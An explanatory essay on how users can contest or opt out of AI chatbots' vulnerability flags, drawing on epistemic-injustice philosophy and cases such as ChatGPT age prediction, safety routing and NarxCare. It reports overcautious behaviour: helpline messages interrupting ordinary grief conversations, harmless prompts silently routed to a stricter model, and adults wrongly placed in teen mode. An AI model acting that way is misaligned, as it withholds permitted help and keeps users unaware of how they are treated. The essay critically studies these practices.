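# How users can contest, correct or opt out of an AI system's judgement that they are vulnerable

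## What a vulnerability flag is and what can be done about one

A vulnerability flag is an AI service's judgement that a user is at heightened risk, where that judgement changes how the service treats them. The risk may come from youth, a suicidal crisis, an illness or a growing reliance on the service. Some flags stay with an account for months, while others affect a single reply. Flags are meant to protect people, but services also flag some users by mistake and others who don't want the protection.

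OpenAI's software uses behaviour and account data to estimate the ages of people who use its chatbot, ChatGPT. If it wrongly estimates that an adult is under 18, it can move their account to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra limits on violent and sexual material. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few subscribers have complained of this, but it names none of them and gives no error rate. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* confirms that a new estimate can move an account out of the adult version even if its owner gave a date of birth at sign-up.

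A widow might tell a chatbot that she no longer sees the point of cooking dinner, ask for help with a letter to her husband's old friends, and get a reply that opens with a helpline number. A user of OpenAI's forum described a similar problem in *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, complaining that hotline numbers kept interrupting plainly autobiographical conversations and that each interruption added to the frustration. This is one person's account, and there is nothing to check it against.

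The software has misclassified both people. The subscriber can settle the matter with a passport, but the widow has no document that would show she is grieving and not suicidal. Her best evidence is her own word, which the software has just misinterpreted.

### What a flag is about, how long it lasts and what it triggers

The evidence that could show a flag to be wrong depends on what the flag claims about the user. Age can be checked against a date of birth. An acute crisis may pass by the next day, and someone in one can have reasons to deny it. A lasting condition, such as an eating disorder or dementia, may have been diagnosed, but even an accurate diagnosis can be irrelevant to the conversation. Growing dependence is harder still to confirm or rule out, because it is a pattern across weeks and the user may be the last to notice it. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026),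 a philosophical proposal for governing chatbots that address people in the language of care, points out that users mostly experience deepening attachment as things going well.

Flags also differ in how long they last. Safety routing passes a sensitive message to a different, more cautious model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* quotes a post in which Nick Turley, who runs the ChatGPT app, describes this as a temporary switch that happens message by message. Other judgements last for a conversation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to read an ambiguous request in the light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, so a remark from an hour ago can change the answer to an ordinary-looking question. An age flag covers the whole account. Short flags do less damage when they are wrong, but they are awkward to contest because there may be nothing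 left to correct by the time the user objects, whereas an account-level flag leaves a record the user can dispute.

The consequences run from slight to serious. At the light end, OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* describes a small notice such as "Help is available". An age flag takes things away, including romantic roleplay and some features. The heaviest consequence is an alert to another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* sets out how this works for users who have named an adult in advance:

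- Automated monitoring picks up talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
- ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation personally.
- A small team of trained people reviews the situation.
- If the reviewers share the concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a brief notification.

Human review comes before the one step that nobody can take back, which seems the right place for it.

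### Wrong flags and missed cases

A wrong flag, or false positive, is a flag on someone who does not have the condition. A missed case, or false negative, is someone who has the condition but gets no flag. With any given detector, a designer who lowers the threshold for flagging will miss fewer people but wrongly flag more. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* publicly commits the company to defaulting to the under-18 experience whenever it isn't confident about someone's age, and to giving adults ways to prove their age. The policy accepts in advance that some adults, such as the late-night subscriber, will be wrongly treated as minors.

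Accepting many wrong flags of one kind does not reduce missed cases of another. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. On an account linked to a parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old told ChatGPT that she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper, and chatted about self-harm for 15 minutes. The parent received no alert. There was also no alert after a half-hour session on another account, in which the tester wrote of needing a plan to end it, or after an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. The testers were acting, and ChatGPT may have detected the danger in some other way, but a parent relying on the alert would not have been warned.

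### How a model can grade vulnerability from text

The most detailed public account of how software might make these judgements is a research paper, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It studied about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, values that weren't their own or actions they regretted. It measured vulnerability as one of four "amplifying factors" that might make these outcomes more likely. The ratings did not change the answers users received.

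A small model first screened out conversations with nothing relevant in them. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then followed written instructions to rate the remaining 110,233 for vulnerability on a four-level scale. The instructions define vulnerability as compromised capacity for full autonomy that leaves the user more open to harm.

| Level | The user's state | An example from the instructions |
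|---|---|---|
| None | Stable, with adequate support and ordinary stress | Someone who has managed type 1 diabetes for about 15 years wants help with meal planning |
| Mild | A single stressor, with good coping | Three weeks after a breakup, someone is heartbroken but seeing friends and looking into rock climbing |
| Moderate | Acute distress, major upheaval or several stressors at once | A parent learned last week that their eight-year-old has leukaemia |
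| Severe | Acute crisis, near-total isolation or danger, with badly compromised judgement | Someone has not left home for two weeks and keeps having thoughts of self-harm |

The instructions give more weight to the distress a user expresses than to the objective facts, and good support lowers the rating. Suicidal thoughts, even passive ones, or an active eating disorder make a case severe regardless of other factors. Being under 18 typically raises the rating by one level, so a 16-year-old with normal nerves about college applications is rated mild, while an adult would be rated none. The model must not infer distress from typos or fragmented sentences, but it may infer distress that nobody has stated from, for example, news of a relative's serious illness.

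The widow's rating would depend on the rule about passive suicidal thoughts. The person in the severe example keeps thinking "what's the point", and the widow has said almost the same thing about dinner. A model could rate her as mild or severe depending on how it interprets her words.

Sharma and colleagues rate dependence separately, with one scale for reliance, meaning that the user needs the AI to function, and another for emotional attachment to it. The instructions tell the model to judge reliance by what happens when the AI is unavailable, so a user who functions normally without it is rated "none" however many hours they spend on it.

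Opus 4.5's ratings matched a human labeller's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, across 50 conversations graded on all seven of the study's scales. These figures pool the seven scales, so they don't show how accurate the vulnerability ratings are on their own. The vulnerability scale is also so short that one level separates a frightened parent with a sick child from a person in immediate danger. In a check on 5,000 conversations, the screening step discarded about 9% of those that the full rating would have put at moderate or severe on at least one amplifying factor.

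About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. When severe cases are that rare, most of a live detector's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose a detector catches 95% of severe cases and wrongly flags 5% of all other conversations. Out of 300,000 conversations, 1,000 are severe. The detector catches 950 of them and misses 50, but it also flags 14,950 of the other 299,000, so about 94% of its flags are wrong. Cutting the wrong-flag rate to 1% still leaves roughly three wrong flags for every right one. Many of the wrong flags would presumably fall on people who are having a hard time, though not a severe one, which makes a gentle response easier to defend, but not an alert to a relative.

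### Layers, and protections that do harm

The scale rates one conversation at a time, whereas a flag on an account treats vulnerability as a lasting trait of the person. Bioethicists have argued against that view for years in the context of medical research, where rules for "vulnerable populations" determine who gets special protection. Florencia Luna's alternative, as Xu and colleagues present it, is to think of vulnerability in layers. A person is vulnerable to something, in relation to someone, under certain conditions, and each of those layers can come and go. Someone robust may become vulnerable within months, after a diagnosis or a divorce, and the same person may be hard to mislead about facts but easily hurt by a companion's coldness.

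Xu and colleagues conclude from this that membership of a group should raise a service's starting level of caution, but the situation in the conversation should decide what the service does. Its assessment should expire when the situation ends. They make a partial exception for minors because their greatest worry is that thousands of ordinary chats will shape a child's idea of a relationship, and that risk may never produce a cue in any single chat.

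The rule fits crisis flags well. It is less useful for age, which does not come and go, and it is hard to reconcile with detecting dependence. The same authors want systems to spot attachment forming across many conversations, which will be difficult if every assessment lapses. Spotting it seems to require some memory of the user, and that memory creates the risk of a lasting label.

Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguish the vulnerability all humans share from the kind caused by circumstances such as poverty or bereavement. They also identify a pathogenic kind, which is created or worsened by a response meant to help. Xu and colleagues bring this idea into the debate too. If the widow reacts to the helpline number by no longer mentioning her husband, or by switching to a chatbot with no safeguards, the protection has left her worse off. Xu and colleagues expect restrictions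 to push people towards unregulated models, though they support this more with argument than with measurement. The concept does not justify simply dropping safeguards, because a chatbot that soothes someone so well that she puts off calling a doctor has also done harm by trying to help.

### Four remedies

What a flagged user can do depends on notice, which means telling users that a flag exists, what it changes and what they can do about it. Someone who doesn't know about a flag may notice that the answers have changed but won't know why.

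The other remedies are disputes, self-declarations and opt-outs. If the widow learns of the flag and says "I am not suicidal", she is disputing it as false, and someone or something must then decide whether she is right. If she says "My husband died in March, I'm grieving, and I see a counsellor on Thursdays", she is making a self-declaration, a user's own statement about their age, condition or circumstances, offered without proof. She could make it before any flag existed, and another user might make one to ask for more protection, say while recovering from an eating disorder. If she says "Whatever you make of me, stop showing me that number", she is opting out, which means choosing not to be assessed or not to have a safeguard applied. She can do this even if she accepts that the flag is right. The changes proposed in the *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*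 post include a way to report misfires, which would serve disputes, and a switch to turn hotline prompts off, which would be an opt-out.

Each remedy requires something different from the service. In a dispute, the service must decide the facts, and it may demand verification, meaning proof by document, face scan or third party instead of the user's word. With a self-declaration, it must give the user's word some weight. With an opt-out, it only has to decide whether this person may refuse this safeguard, not whether they have the condition. All of these remedies are open to gaming, meaning that someone who does have the condition can use one to escape the protection. For example, a 16-year-old can declare that he is 19, and a man with a plan to kill himself can say that he is only grieving.

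That possibility gives a service a reason to doubt what users say about themselves, and this doubt can wrong them. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where a hearer believes a speaker less than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Her central example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in 1930s Alabama refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black defendant, despite clear evidence that he is telling the truth. Fricker argues that besides the terrible harm of convicting him, the jury wrongs him as a knower, by refusing to treat him as a source of knowledge even about what he himself did. A hearer who disbelieves a truthful person because of misleading evidence, not prejudice, has made a mistake but has not committed testimonial injustice, so a wrong flag is not automatically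 a case of it. The widow would have a stronger complaint if the service gave her "I am not suicidal" less weight because bereaved or depressed people, as a class, supposedly don't know their own minds.

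## When acting on a flag wrongs the user as a knower

Suppose the widow answers the helpline message with "I am not suicidal, I just miss him", and the next reply carries the same number in the same careful tone. She has lost nothing she could put a price on, yet she may feel that the service has taken her for a liar or a fool. Philosophers who study medical software have argued that people in her position have a real complaint. Adapted to vulnerability flags, the argument has four steps:

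1. People usually have evidence about their own condition that the system lacks.
2. Once the system has flagged them, it discounts what they say about that condition.
3. The discount is larger than the evidence warrants.
4. So the people who run the system wrong them as knowers, even if no other harm follows.

The argument applies even if flags are accurate on the whole, because a company could run an excellent detector and still ignore the few users who correctly say the detector is wrong about them.

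### What users know, and what a flag does to their word

The late-night subscriber knows his age, and software that estimates it from his habits has far weaker evidence. The widow knows what she meant by the remark about dinner and whether she has thought of killing herself. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) contrasts two kinds of patient. When a patient reports pain and an X-ray shows a broken bone, the doctor hardly has to decide whether to trust the patient. With chronic pain, the patient's report is often the main or only evidence. The subscriber's age is more like the broken bone, because it can be checked against other evidence, while the widow's grief is more like chronic pain, because others know of it mainly through what she tells them.

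The first step is weaker when a flag is partly a forecast, because someone can report honestly and accurately how he feels today and still be a poor judge of how he will be next month. In *Privilege Under Review*, a paper on epistemic injustice and health AI, Hummel (2026) borrows a condition from the philosopher Morten Fibieger Byskov: a person can be wronged as a knower only on a subject about which they have relevant knowledge. Byskov's example is airline passengers, who badly want a safe flight but have no claim to a say in how to fly the plane. A man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening has more relevant knowledge than those passengers, since he knows what the evenings are like, but he may be no better than the software at predicting where the habit will lead.

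The second step needs more care than it usually gets. When the software first flags the widow, she has said nothing about suicide, so there is no statement to discount. Even after her denial, showing the number again need not mean that anyone disbelieves her. Suppose the designers think that 98 of every 100 people who say what she said are telling the truth. They might still show the number to all 100 as a precaution for the other two, because it barely inconveniences the rest.

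A decision shows disbelief when the widow's answer ought to affect it but doesn't, as when the service would alert her trusted contact on the same evidence whether or not she had explained herself. Fricker, as Hummel presents her, distinguishes an informant, who tells you something, from a mere source of information, a state of affairs from which you can work something out. A detector uses the widow's messages in the second way, as signs. Doctors also do this when they notice a tremor while listening to a patient's answer, and they do the patient no wrong by it. It becomes a wrong when the answer itself is only ever treated as one more sign.

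### A risk score against a patient's word

Pozzi's main case is Kathryn, a woman whose story comes from a 2021 article in *Wired*. In July 2020 a hospital discharged her while her condition was still precarious, telling her she might not know "how high some risk scores are in your chart". The scores came from NarxCare, commercial software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. It works with prescription drug monitoring programmes, the databases that American doctors and pharmacists check before supplying controlled drugs. Pharmacies also turned Kathryn away. She knew she wasn't addicted and had never misused drugs, but saying so could not overturn the score.

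In Pozzi's analysis, the doctors used the score as a "marker of trustworthiness", a cue for deciding whether to believe someone. People need such cues, but this was a bad one for two reasons. NarxCare's maker does not disclose how it weighs its inputs, so neither doctor nor patient can examine the result. The score also relies on population-wide correlations with factors such as the number of doctors someone has seen, and applying these to a particular patient requires looking at that patient's circumstances. A person with a rare, painful illness may see many doctors because the first few couldn't help.

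There is some evidence that doctors act this way. In a study by Leichtling and colleagues, which Pozzi cites, clinicians who saw a worrying profile for a new patient reported declining to prescribe, except for acute conditions they could verify. This supports the second step of the argument, but it is little evidence for or against the third, because it doesn't show how many of those patients were telling the truth.

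The better evidence for the third step is a 2021 validation study by Cochran and colleagues, which Hummel describes. They compared a NarxCare overdose score with the World Health Organization's screening test for substance use. Patients whom the score flagged too readily were more likely to report disability, poor general health and severe pain, so the score tended to over-flag people with good reason to ask for painkillers. The screening test is a questionnaire about the patient's own drug use, so the researchers in effect took patients' word as the standard and found the software inaccurate by it. A defender of NarxCare could answer that some patients lied on the questionnaire, though they had less to gain by lying to researchers than to a prescriber.

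Critics asked what software adds to a problem medicine already had, since doctors disbelieved women and Black patients about pain long before risk scores existed. Pozzi replied that the scores spread the same error much further and make it harder to undo. A second doctor may reject the first one's prejudiced judgement, whereas a flawed score reaches every doctor and pharmacist who looks the patient up. Pozzi's original paper calls this a "contestability vacuum", in which patients have no way to get an inaccurate score corrected. Pozzi also claims in the reply that the law requires doctors to observe the programmes' recommendations, but the original paper supports only the weaker claim that 13 states require healthcare workers to consult the records. A doctor who must look at a score may still disagree with it, although one who fears prosecution for overprescribing may not feel free to.

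The comparison with chatbots holds in part. One rule about how to treat a denial can apply to millions of users at once, so an error in the rule spreads as NarxCare's errors do. But the widow can switch to another app, while Kathryn's score followed her to the pharmacy, and an unwanted phone number does much less harm than untreated pain. The harm from an alert to a relative falls somewhere in between.

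### Denials read as symptoms

Digital phenotyping means inferring someone's mental state from data their devices collect, such as movement, calls and screen time. In *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Slack and Barclay (2023) ask what will happen when patients disagree with the inference.

They expect disagreements to be common. In one study they describe, Henson and colleagues followed 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 without it for three to six months, worked out each person's usual pattern from phone data and surveys, and looked for departures from it. The method predicted relapse with 89% sensitivity and 75% specificity, so about one in four cases without a relapse would still have set off a warning. Many such warnings have ordinary explanations, such as a phone left on a table all afternoon or an owner who broke a leg and stopped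 going out.

The owner can give that explanation in one sentence, but others have to accept it. Slack and Barclay doubt that this will happen for psychiatric patients, because clinicians may treat the disavowal as a further symptom. They cite research in which patients said that staff took their denial of illness, or their reluctance to take medication, as a manifestation of the illness. They also describe a case from the psychologist Richard Bentall, in which a man named Andrew, who had a history of psychosis, wore a suit to his grandmother's funeral. Staff read the suit as a sign of grandiosity and his manners as "excessively polite", and he was detained on a psychiatric ward, although he had reported nothing unusual and had done nothing irrational.

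This discount is circular, because the flag gives a reason to doubt the denial and the doubted denial then strengthens the flag. It is usually a mistake in handling evidence. A denial points towards illness only if ill people deny being ill more often than well people do. Nearly everyone who is not suicidal will say so when asked, so suicidal people can hardly deny it more often. Admitting to suicidal thoughts and denying them also can't both make danger more likely than it seemed before the person answered.

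Another of Slack and Barclay's cases is less clear. A young man on a ward in Munich said that he was related to the leader of the Soviet Union. His psychiatrist dismissed this as a delusion, but it was true. The psychiatrist's initial doubt seems reasonable to me, since few patients who say this can be right.

The fault lay in stopping there, when a few questions or a phone call could have settled the matter. Refusing to check, unlike initial scepticism, makes the patient's word worthless whatever he says.

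Sometimes, though, it is justified to give a person's word less weight. Slack and Barclay accept that delusions can legitimately reduce someone's credibility, and Pozzi says that doctors need not take patients at face value when they have valid reasons for doubt. Suppose a man has not slept for three nights, has given away his savings and says he has never felt better. His doctor can reasonably give that claim little weight, because not sleeping and giving away his savings are evidence of mania that does not depend on his denying it. The doubt should also be limited to his claim to be well. It gives the doctor no reason to disbelieve him about his age or the side effects of his pills, and it should end when the episode does. Slack and Barclay object that psychiatric diagnoses are "sticky" and go on lowering a person's credibility for years.

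A 16-year-old who says he is 19 raises a different problem. He knows his age, so anyone who doubts him is questioning his honesty, not his competence as a knower. They have reason to, because he wants something that only adults can have. The adult subscriber types the same words, so the software can't tell the two apart from the text. A shop assistant who asks every young-looking customer for identification isn't accusing the 25-year-olds of lying. People in a crisis can also have a motive to hide it, and how much a denial should then count depends on how often people in danger make one.

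Slack and Barclay advise that a result from digital sensing should at most start a conversation, and should never by itself justify detention or forced treatment. In the widow's case, that would mean asking her what she meant by the remark about dinner before making any serious decision based on it.

### Prejudice, statistics and the burden of proof

One objection is that a statistical error involves no prejudice and so falls outside Fricker's definition. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book, Fricker (2007) says that hearers have to rely on stereotypes when they judge a stranger's credibility, and that this can be entirely proper. In her account, a judgement is prejudiced when it resists counterevidence because of some emotional investment. A classifier that overestimates risk among bereaved people has no obvious emotional investment.

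Hummel makes this objection to the medical literature. Researchers have good evidence that clinicians rely too heavily on software (automation bias), but trusting a machine too much is not the same as being prejudiced against a patient. Pozzi replied to an earlier critic that legal pressure and secrecy also stop doctors from questioning the score. That may be right, but neither is a form of prejudice, so the reply doesn't answer Hummel's objection.

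Prejudice can enter through a system's inputs. NarxCare's inputs may include criminal history, and Pozzi points out that this counts against racial minorities whom American police watch more closely. Mollema's (2025) taxonomy of epistemic injustice in AI lists "the discriminatory automation of testimonial prejudice" as one of its sources. A chatbot company could do something similar by instructing its system to discount what depressed people say about themselves. If the company kept the instruction after its own data showed it was wrong, this would closely resemble the cases Fricker describes.

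Others loosen the definition of epistemic injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) count it as epistemic injustice when someone incorrectly reduces a person's credibility because of that person's subordinate position, even if the person doesn't belong to a marginalised group. They imagine a university dean deciding whether to try to keep an art historian. The head of department says that losing her would hurt, but analytics software predicts that it would make no difference, and the dean goes with the software. They say that if the software really does judge better, the department head has suffered no epistemic harm. In their example it doesn't, because it relies on citation counts that mean little in art history, so the dean has wronged a colleague who knew better. Under this definition, almost any user of a large company's service could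 have a claim, which makes the charge easier to bring but less serious than the one Fricker had in mind.

The example also brings them closer to Hummel, since both sides think it matters whether the person or the system is the better guide to the question at hand. Hummel accepts that NarxCare involves epistemic injustice, because the scores are inaccurate enough that the people they override know something relevant. But he rejects presuming this for every system. He asks for evidence that the injustice is present, and warns that false accusations could keep useful tools out of hospitals and weaken the charge where it is true.

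That demand is fair but hard to meet for chatbots. Someone would have to take a sample of flagged users who denied the flag, find out how many were right, and compare the result with the weight the system had given their denials. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of their model's ratings with a human labeller's can't replace this test, because both judged the same text and neither could know what the user had left out. The company ought to do the testing, since it has the necessary records and users don't. Until it does, users can't prove the injustice, nor can the company claim to know that it discounts their denials by the right amount. Hummel recognises a version of this difficulty himself when he says that insisting on evidence can be unjust if the accepted kinds of evidence leave out what only the affected people are in a position to know.

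Giving a user the right amount of credibility may not be enough either. Luzzi argues that a hearer can commit testimonial injustice while giving a speaker exactly the credibility she deserves, if two prejudices cancel out. A system might give the widow less credibility because she is bereaved and more because she writes like a professional, and reach a fair result by luck. An audit of average accuracy alone would miss this, but it would make more sense to measure the simpler errors first, since nobody has yet done so.

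### When the flag helps

The last step of the argument is that people can suffer this wrong without any other harm. Symons and Alvarado defend it with a storyline from the sitcom *Everybody Hates Chris*. Chris, a Black teenager at a mostly white school, gets extra help from a teacher who assumes that he is less able and has no father at home. She puts him forward for a scholarship meant for children from single-parent families who rent. When he tells her that he has two parents and they own their house, she answers "Sure you do." Chris gains materially from her mistake, but she still doesn't believe what he tells her about his own family.

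Fricker's opening example is closer to the widow's case. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The dead man's father tells her that there is female intuition and then there are facts. Fricker thinks he may mean well, because he sees that Marge is under great strain and wants her to take what he regards as a more objective view. But his kindness helps to silence her, because he treats her distress as a reason to dismiss what she has noticed.

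These examples make the fourth step plausible, but they don't settle how much the wrong matters. Hummel's second demand is for evidence that an injustice makes a system's effects undesirable once everything else has been weighed. He argues that preventing harm, which medical ethics also values, could in principle justify tolerating some epistemic injustice. Most people would accept a safeguard that sometimes irritated a widow if it prevented even a few deaths. It would be harder to defend one that ignored her when listening would have been just as safe, and a company can't know whether listening is as safe until it has tried it. Symons and Alvarado add that the person wronged may also judge the trade-off worthwhile, but only if she can see that a trade-off is being made.

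Giving less weight to what users say about themselves can also hurt people who want more protection. Slack and Barclay mention the worry that emergency staff might turn away someone who asks for help in a mental health crisis because an algorithm has rated their need for acute care as low. A user who says "I am not safe tonight" deserves to be believed as much as one who says "I am fine", and doubting the first is likely to do far more harm.

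### Whether software can commit the injustice

In Kathryn's case, a doctor heard her, looked at the score and chose what to do. When the widow types her denial into a chatbot, probably no person reads it. If testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer, it is not clear that anyone has committed it against her.

One way round this is to separate the injustice from the blame. *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* (2025), a paper from Virginia Tech, argues that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice even when the hearer is not to blame, because prejudice so often works below conscious thought. That helps with doctors who absorbed a stereotype without noticing. But it still assumes the hearer has a mind in which the stereotype can work, and the question of whether a language model has anything like that is too unsettled to base a complaints procedure on.

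Fricker's account of power offers a better route. She allows that social power can operate without any particular person exercising it, as when members of a group come to think that voting isn't for people like them, even though nobody is excluding them. Pozzi quotes Elizabeth Anderson's similar point about testimony, that exclusion becomes structural when institutions shut people out "without anyone having to decide to do so". In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that public institutions such as the police, juries and complaints panels also need the virtue of testimonial justice, because people who can't get a fair hearing can't contest the wrongs done to them. She is writing about political freedom, and a chatbot company differs from a police force, but a company that decides whether to tell a user's family that the user may be suicidal has taken on some of the same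 responsibility.

Symons and Alvarado reject the defence that technology is innocent and only its users do wrong. A loaded gun does nothing by itself, they say, but bringing one into a bar fight changes the harm that follows. They argue that the specific danger of data-driven systems is their opacity, which prevents people from finding and correcting errors. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) likewise argue that epistemic justice requires attention to power in how people develop and use these systems.

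It seems safest to say that a company can wrong the widow through its software, whether or not the software itself can wrong her. People at the company decided what a denial would change, or failed to decide, and they can revise the rule. Crawford argues in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* that testimonial injustice is wrong because the hearer treats the speaker in a way the hearer could not justify to her. A designer could test the rule by trying to justify it to the widow. She might accept "We show this number to everyone who mentions death, because we can't tell who needs it", but not "We ignore what grieving people tell us about themselves".

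### Four goods a remedy might restore

"Being taken seriously" covers several things that a flagged user might want back, and a remedy can supply one without the others.

| Good | What it means for the user | How a user can lack it and still have another |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the flag | She knows that the flag exists and what it changes | The service quietly removes a wrong flag, so her record is correct but she never learns of it |
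| A correct record | What the service has recorded about her is true | A support worker believes her but can't alter the flag |
| Belief in her word | The service gives what she says the weight it deserves | She proves her claim with a document after the service has ignored her statement |
| Authority over her own risks | She decides which risks to her own wellbeing she will run | The service accepts everything she says and keeps the safeguard on anyway |

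Symons and Alvarado discuss the case of Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York whose record showed him to be a model of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down, citing his score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Rodriguez compared his survey answers with other inmates' and identified one question that seemed to be inflating his score. A supervisor agreed with him and wrote to the prison authorities to ask for a reassessment, but the score stayed the same. The supervisor took Rodriguez's word and reasoning seriously but had no power to change the score.

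Verification can correct a user's record without the service taking his word for anything. Suppose a subscriber writes that he is 34, and the service leaves his account in teen mode until he uploads his passport. His record is now correct, which may be all he cares about. But the service relied on the government that issued the passport, not on his statement. Even an operator convinced that every user lies about their age could have run the same check and reached the same result. In the vocabulary Hummel takes from Fricker, the passport is a source of information, and the subscriber has not yet served as an informant. If the software misjudges him on another matter next month, the service will give his word no more weight than it did before.

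Asking a user for a document isn't necessarily an insult. When honest and dishonest people say the same thing and the stakes justify checking, a document may be the fairest way to tell them apart, especially if the service asks everyone in the same position for one. But a company can't cite an identity check as proof that it listens to its users. The service can't correct the widow's record unless someone there is prepared to believe her.

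Authority is a separate issue again, because it doesn't depend on who is right about the facts. Slack and Barclay cite research in which staff overrode some psychiatric patients' advance directives, instructions the patients had written while they were well. Staff could do this without doubting the patients' honesty or how well they understood their condition when they wrote the directives. Similarly, a service might respect the widow's account of herself, as Xu and colleagues recommend, and still refuse to let her turn off the helpline message. Her complaint would then be about who gets to decide, and more evidence about her state of mind wouldn't resolve it.

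## Telling users that they have been flagged

The widow can't correct a judgement she doesn't know about. If the service passes her messages to a more cautious model without telling her, she may notice that the replies have turned stiff and assume a software update is the cause. She won't think to write "I am not suicidal", because she doesn't know that she has been flagged as suicidal.

A designer therefore has to decide first whether to tell users about flagging, when, in what words and through whom. These choices constrain one another. A warning at sign-up can't mention the remark that will set off a flag six months later, and by the time a notice can quote that remark, the user can no longer choose to keep it to herself.

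### What silence costs

Users need to know they have been flagged to refuse a safeguard or supply missing information, as well as to dispute the flag. The widow can't refuse a safeguard she doesn't know about, and she has little reason to mention that she sees a counsellor if she doesn't know it matters.

Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that secrecy also harms people by stopping them from making sense of how a system treats them. Hermeneutical injustice is Fricker's term for cases where a gap in a society's shared concepts prevents someone from understanding their own experience. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed. Wood came to understand what had happened to her after talking to Lin Farley at Cornell University, who had been discussing unwanted advances with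 her seminar students, and the term came out of comparing these experiences.

Algorithmic profiling, meaning automated inference about people from their personal data, makes it hard for users to compare their treatment with other people's. Each user sees only the version of the service fitted to her, a condition that Milano and Prunkl call epistemic fragmentation. A woman who sees only advertisements for badly paid jobs can't tell whether everyone gets the same ones. Likewise, a widow who gets stiff replies from an AI system can't tell whether everyone gets them or only people who mention a death.

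Milano and Prunkl write about feeds, search results and advertisements. They call the result an injustice partly because it falls hardest on groups that already face discrimination. Without figures, nobody can assume that a chatbot's wrong flags also fall hardest on those groups. Their argument also shows a limit of individual notices. The widow's notice covers only her own flag, and people whom the detector missed get no notice.

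Since April 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model called REACH VET to search health records for patients at high risk of suicide. According to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), The Fuller Project reported that the model gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women. A woman the model missed for that reason got no call, so she had no way of knowing that anything had gone wrong. In one of Milano and Prunkl's examples, scientists running statistical checks, not patients, discovered that an American healthcare algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. A service that wants people to understand how it treats them would have to notify individuals and also publish how often it flags and misses people in different groups.

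### How ChatGPT users found out about safety routing

In September 2025 OpenAI announced in a blog post that ChatGPT would send some conversations to a different model in moments of "acute distress". Later that month, users noticed switches in conversations that seemed unrelated to a crisis. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT didn't notify them when this happened.

Users worked out by experiment what triggered a switch to another model. In a technical review, a user who goes by Lex found that harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness. Another user documented the switch, and others got similar results. Prompts that might be requests for something illegal seemed to go to a second destination. These findings come from users and not from OpenAI, so they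 give a fair idea of what could trigger a switch but not of how often one happened.

OpenAI's Nick Turley then wrote in a post, reproduced by Willison (2025), that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. He said it might switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and compared this to how ChatGPT already passed questions that need extra thinking to its reasoning models. He also said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

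The trigger Turley described, "sensitive and emotional topics", is much wider than the one in the blog post. A reader of the post would have expected routing in an emergency, but Turley's wording also covers the widow's letters to her husband's old friends.

Subscribers were angry about both the secrecy of the routing and the routing itself. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and a model menu that no longer offered a real choice. Others found the switching patronising, or thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everybody. Some wanted a way to turn routing off. A visible notice would have met the complaint about secrecy, but adults who had paid to choose their model would still have had reason to complain.

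Disclosure on request is weak notice, because only people who already suspect something will ask, and they learn which model is active but not why. Routing also works message by message, so the widow's question about which model is active may go to a different model from the one that wrote the reply she is asking about.

Still, the answer gave users something to compare, and they compared it in public, which is roughly what Milano and Prunkl think profiling prevents. This happened because many people with strong views about models were annoyed in the same week. A bereaved woman who doesn't read Reddit would have learned nothing from those comparisons. OpenAI may have changed the arrangement since, as Turley was describing a test in its first days. The company does notify users in other cases. ChatGPT warns them that it may alert their trusted contact, and they get an email and a prompt after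 an age prediction.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

Designers can have good reasons not to tell users that they have been flagged. Someone who is barely coping may panic on reading that software has flagged them as a suicide risk. They may feel ashamed that their distress shows and stop talking about it, or start to see themselves as the label describes them. When researchers asked American patients about suicide-risk models, one replied, "I feel like I might end up focusing on that too much", and expected that this would increase their risk.

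That patient was one of 62 whom Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed in three health systems for *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*. Two-thirds reacted favourably to the idea of such a model. Thirteen said without prompting that they worried contacting people could bring on anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen feared coercion, and only one person raised both concerns. Some of those who feared coercion had been hospitalised involuntarily or had police come to their door for a welfare check.

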